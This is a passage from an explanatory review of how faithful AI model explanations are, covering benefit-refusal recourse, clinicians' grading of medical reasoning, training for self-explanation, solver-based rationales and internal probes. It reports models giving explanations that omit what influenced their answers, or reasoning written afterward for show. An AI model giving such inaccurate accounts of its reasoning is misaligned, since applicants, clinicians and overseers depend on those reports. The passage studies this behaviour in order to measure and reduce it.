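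Arunkumar wrote simplified versions of seven real rule systems, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of them, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the refusals where several reasons applied. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact and one was always enough. These percentages count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't describe real applicants.

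**What 20 models wrote**

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and tested how well various checks could identify those that gave recourse. The tests measured AUROC, the chance that a check scores a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation cite a rule that applied? (one reason for refusal, small open models) | 0.93 |
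| Does the explanation cite a rule that applied? (several reasons, all models) | 0.49 |
| A language model judges whether the stated reasons are true (several reasons) | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| A language model judges whether changing the cited facts would work (several reasons) | 0.67 to 0.97 |

Checking correctness is useful only when there is one reason, as the rule about shared facts predicts. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left a person who acted on them still refused. The judges did far better when Arunkumar asked them about the outcome, but one of the three reached only 0.67, so an agency would need to test its judge against the actual rules.

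More capable models usually gave better explanations. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97% of cases, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. Reasoning before answering raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

The problem returned when there were four or more reasons to cover, with the frontier models averaging 84%. A person who breaks five independent rules needs to hear about all five, so the CFPB's comment that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a credit applicant is a poor fit for rules like these.

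Some of the failures came from the prompt, which asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. When Arunkumar asked for every rule that caused the refusal, the 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference to the three models tested. Those models did best when given the complete list of reasons, averaging 95%. An agency that owns the rules can compute that list, so it has little excuse for leaving this to the model.

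Recourse validity is a generous standard, because an explanation meets it if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also had 13 models write directly to the applicant, and applied the changes exactly as proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% of the explanations had recourse validity.

Arunkumar found that if facts such as citizenship are treated as unchangeable, applicants could do nothing to reverse 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals that had several reasons, depending on the programme. An honest explanation would tell these applicants so, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

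### Clinicians' grades for written reasoning

Researchers can check an explanation of a benefit refusal against the rules, but medicine has no complete rulebook, so they ask clinicians to grade a model's written reasoning. These grades measure whether the reasoning is medically sound, not whether it led to the model's answer.

Models often give flawed reasons for correct answers. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 picture quizzes from a medical journal. It answered 81.6% correctly, slightly more than physicians working without reference books. But physicians found flawed reasoning behind 35.5% of the correct answers (about 60). Most of the flaws were in how the model described the image. In one case it recognised malignant syphilis but did not see that two skin lesions, photographed from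 different angles, came from the same disease.

When a model gives a flawed reason for a right answer, it may have relied on the flawed step and been right by luck, or it may have reached the answer some other way and written the step afterwards. The grades don't show which happened. They may also miss flaws, since the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more errors in the model's reasoning. But each physician covered a different specialty, so their questions may have differed in difficulty.

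Models newer than GPT-4V show the same mismatch. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participating physicians had missed, but its reasoning was too incoherent to support the diagnosis. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), experts graded three models against detailed criteria. The models met every criterion for style but only 28.5% to 42.3% of those for clinical reasoning.

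Good writing can also raise the ratings of wrong answers. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians compared a small model's explanations before and after extra training, without knowing which was which. When both versions answered wrongly, the clinicians still rated the trained model's explanation higher, by 0.91 points for clarity and 0.42 for clinical accuracy. A clearer explanation of a wrong answer may well be more dangerous to a hurried reader.

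The choice of cases affects these studies as much as it affects ratings of heat maps. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* reports favourable ratings from three clinicians, but they saw only the 256 cases the model had predicted correctly. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians graded a model's reasoning about hospital patients from 1 to 5. When the model used discharge notes, its reasoning about the risk of death scored 4.30 for accuracy and safety, but its reasoning about readmission scored only 2.80. Agreement between the clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.79.

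More precise instructions could help. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) asks graders whether each step is clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. Automated graders can follow such instructions at scale, and *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports that its automated grader agreed well with experts across 12 models. One of the grader's failures was that it credited a line of reasoning the model had considered and then abandoned.

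### Training models to report what influenced them

If a model's explanations leave out what influenced its answers, developers could reward it for including those influences. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this on two models with 8 billion parameters each in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then had the model explain its answer, and rewarded it for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer or leaving out one that had not.

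In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the answer becomes that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy.

The insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time. Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether the insertion influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it. This correlation started near zero and, with inserted words, rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. If a model mentioned the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.40 would mean that it correctly mentioned or omitted it in about 70% of cases. The paper reports higher figures for hints, but it gives identical figures for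 a different kind of training, so at least one set may be a mistake.

That other training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence. Detecting an influence and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be separate skills.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama reached only 0.18 on hints after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A lender would want a model that also reports influences it wasn't trained to report, which this method doesn't yet provide. Even after training, the researchers judged influence by the original model's answers. Training may have changed those answers, so part of the gain may not come from better reporting.

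### Deriving the reasons from formal rules

A developer can also take the decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It works in four stages:

1. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions, such as "cancer stage = IV".
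2. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, makes the decision and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.
4. A language model turns the result into prose.

The solver looks for changes that reverse the whole decision, so it avoids the housing family's problem. If two conditions each exclude a patient, the list will include both.

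The paper tested ordinary language model systems by editing patients' records so that the stated reasons for exclusion no longer applied. The systems changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. One system's rate rose from 48.9% to 57.7% when the prompt asked it to list every change needed for eligibility. A clinician found about 80% of the checked edits valid, so invalid edits may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

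VERDICT used formal rules without losing accuracy. With GPT-4.1, it matched 90.2% of the labels in one set of 552 cases, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary system. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one rival and 11 of 16 against another. Because they come from one clinician, these preferences are only weak evidence that the explanations are useful, and they don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

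The guarantee that the stated changes would reverse the decision applies to the logical conditions, not to the original documents. If the language model misreads a laboratory result, the solver will apply its logic correctly to the wrong value. On a second set of 363 cases, VERDICT's decisions differed from the official labels 59 times. The researchers traced 10 of these differences to translation errors and 31 to how the system filled in missing information. Both kinds of mistake are visible in the list of conditions, where a patient or doctor can correct them. The final prose could also differ from the solver's result, so a careful reader would check it against that list.

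This approach suits decisions with written criteria, such as those about benefits or student aid. It is much less useful to a recruiter who wants to know which of twenty candidates is most promising, because there are no written rules for that.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Where no rules exist, researchers can try to read the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes about itself. Young describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes (small detectors trained on that activity) to track when a model settles on its answer. The models often settled early, and the reasoning they wrote afterward was more for show than for working out the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that such methods are so complex that only people with advanced expertise can use them.

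In 11.8% of the cases that Young searched, the influence appeared in neither the thinking text nor the answer. A probe might expose such an influence, but its result can also be wrong, so it needs the same tests as any other explanation, such as whether it detects a cause the tester planted. Because a probe requires the model's internal activity as well as its replies, an applicant or outside auditor would depend on the developer for access unless the model's weights are public.
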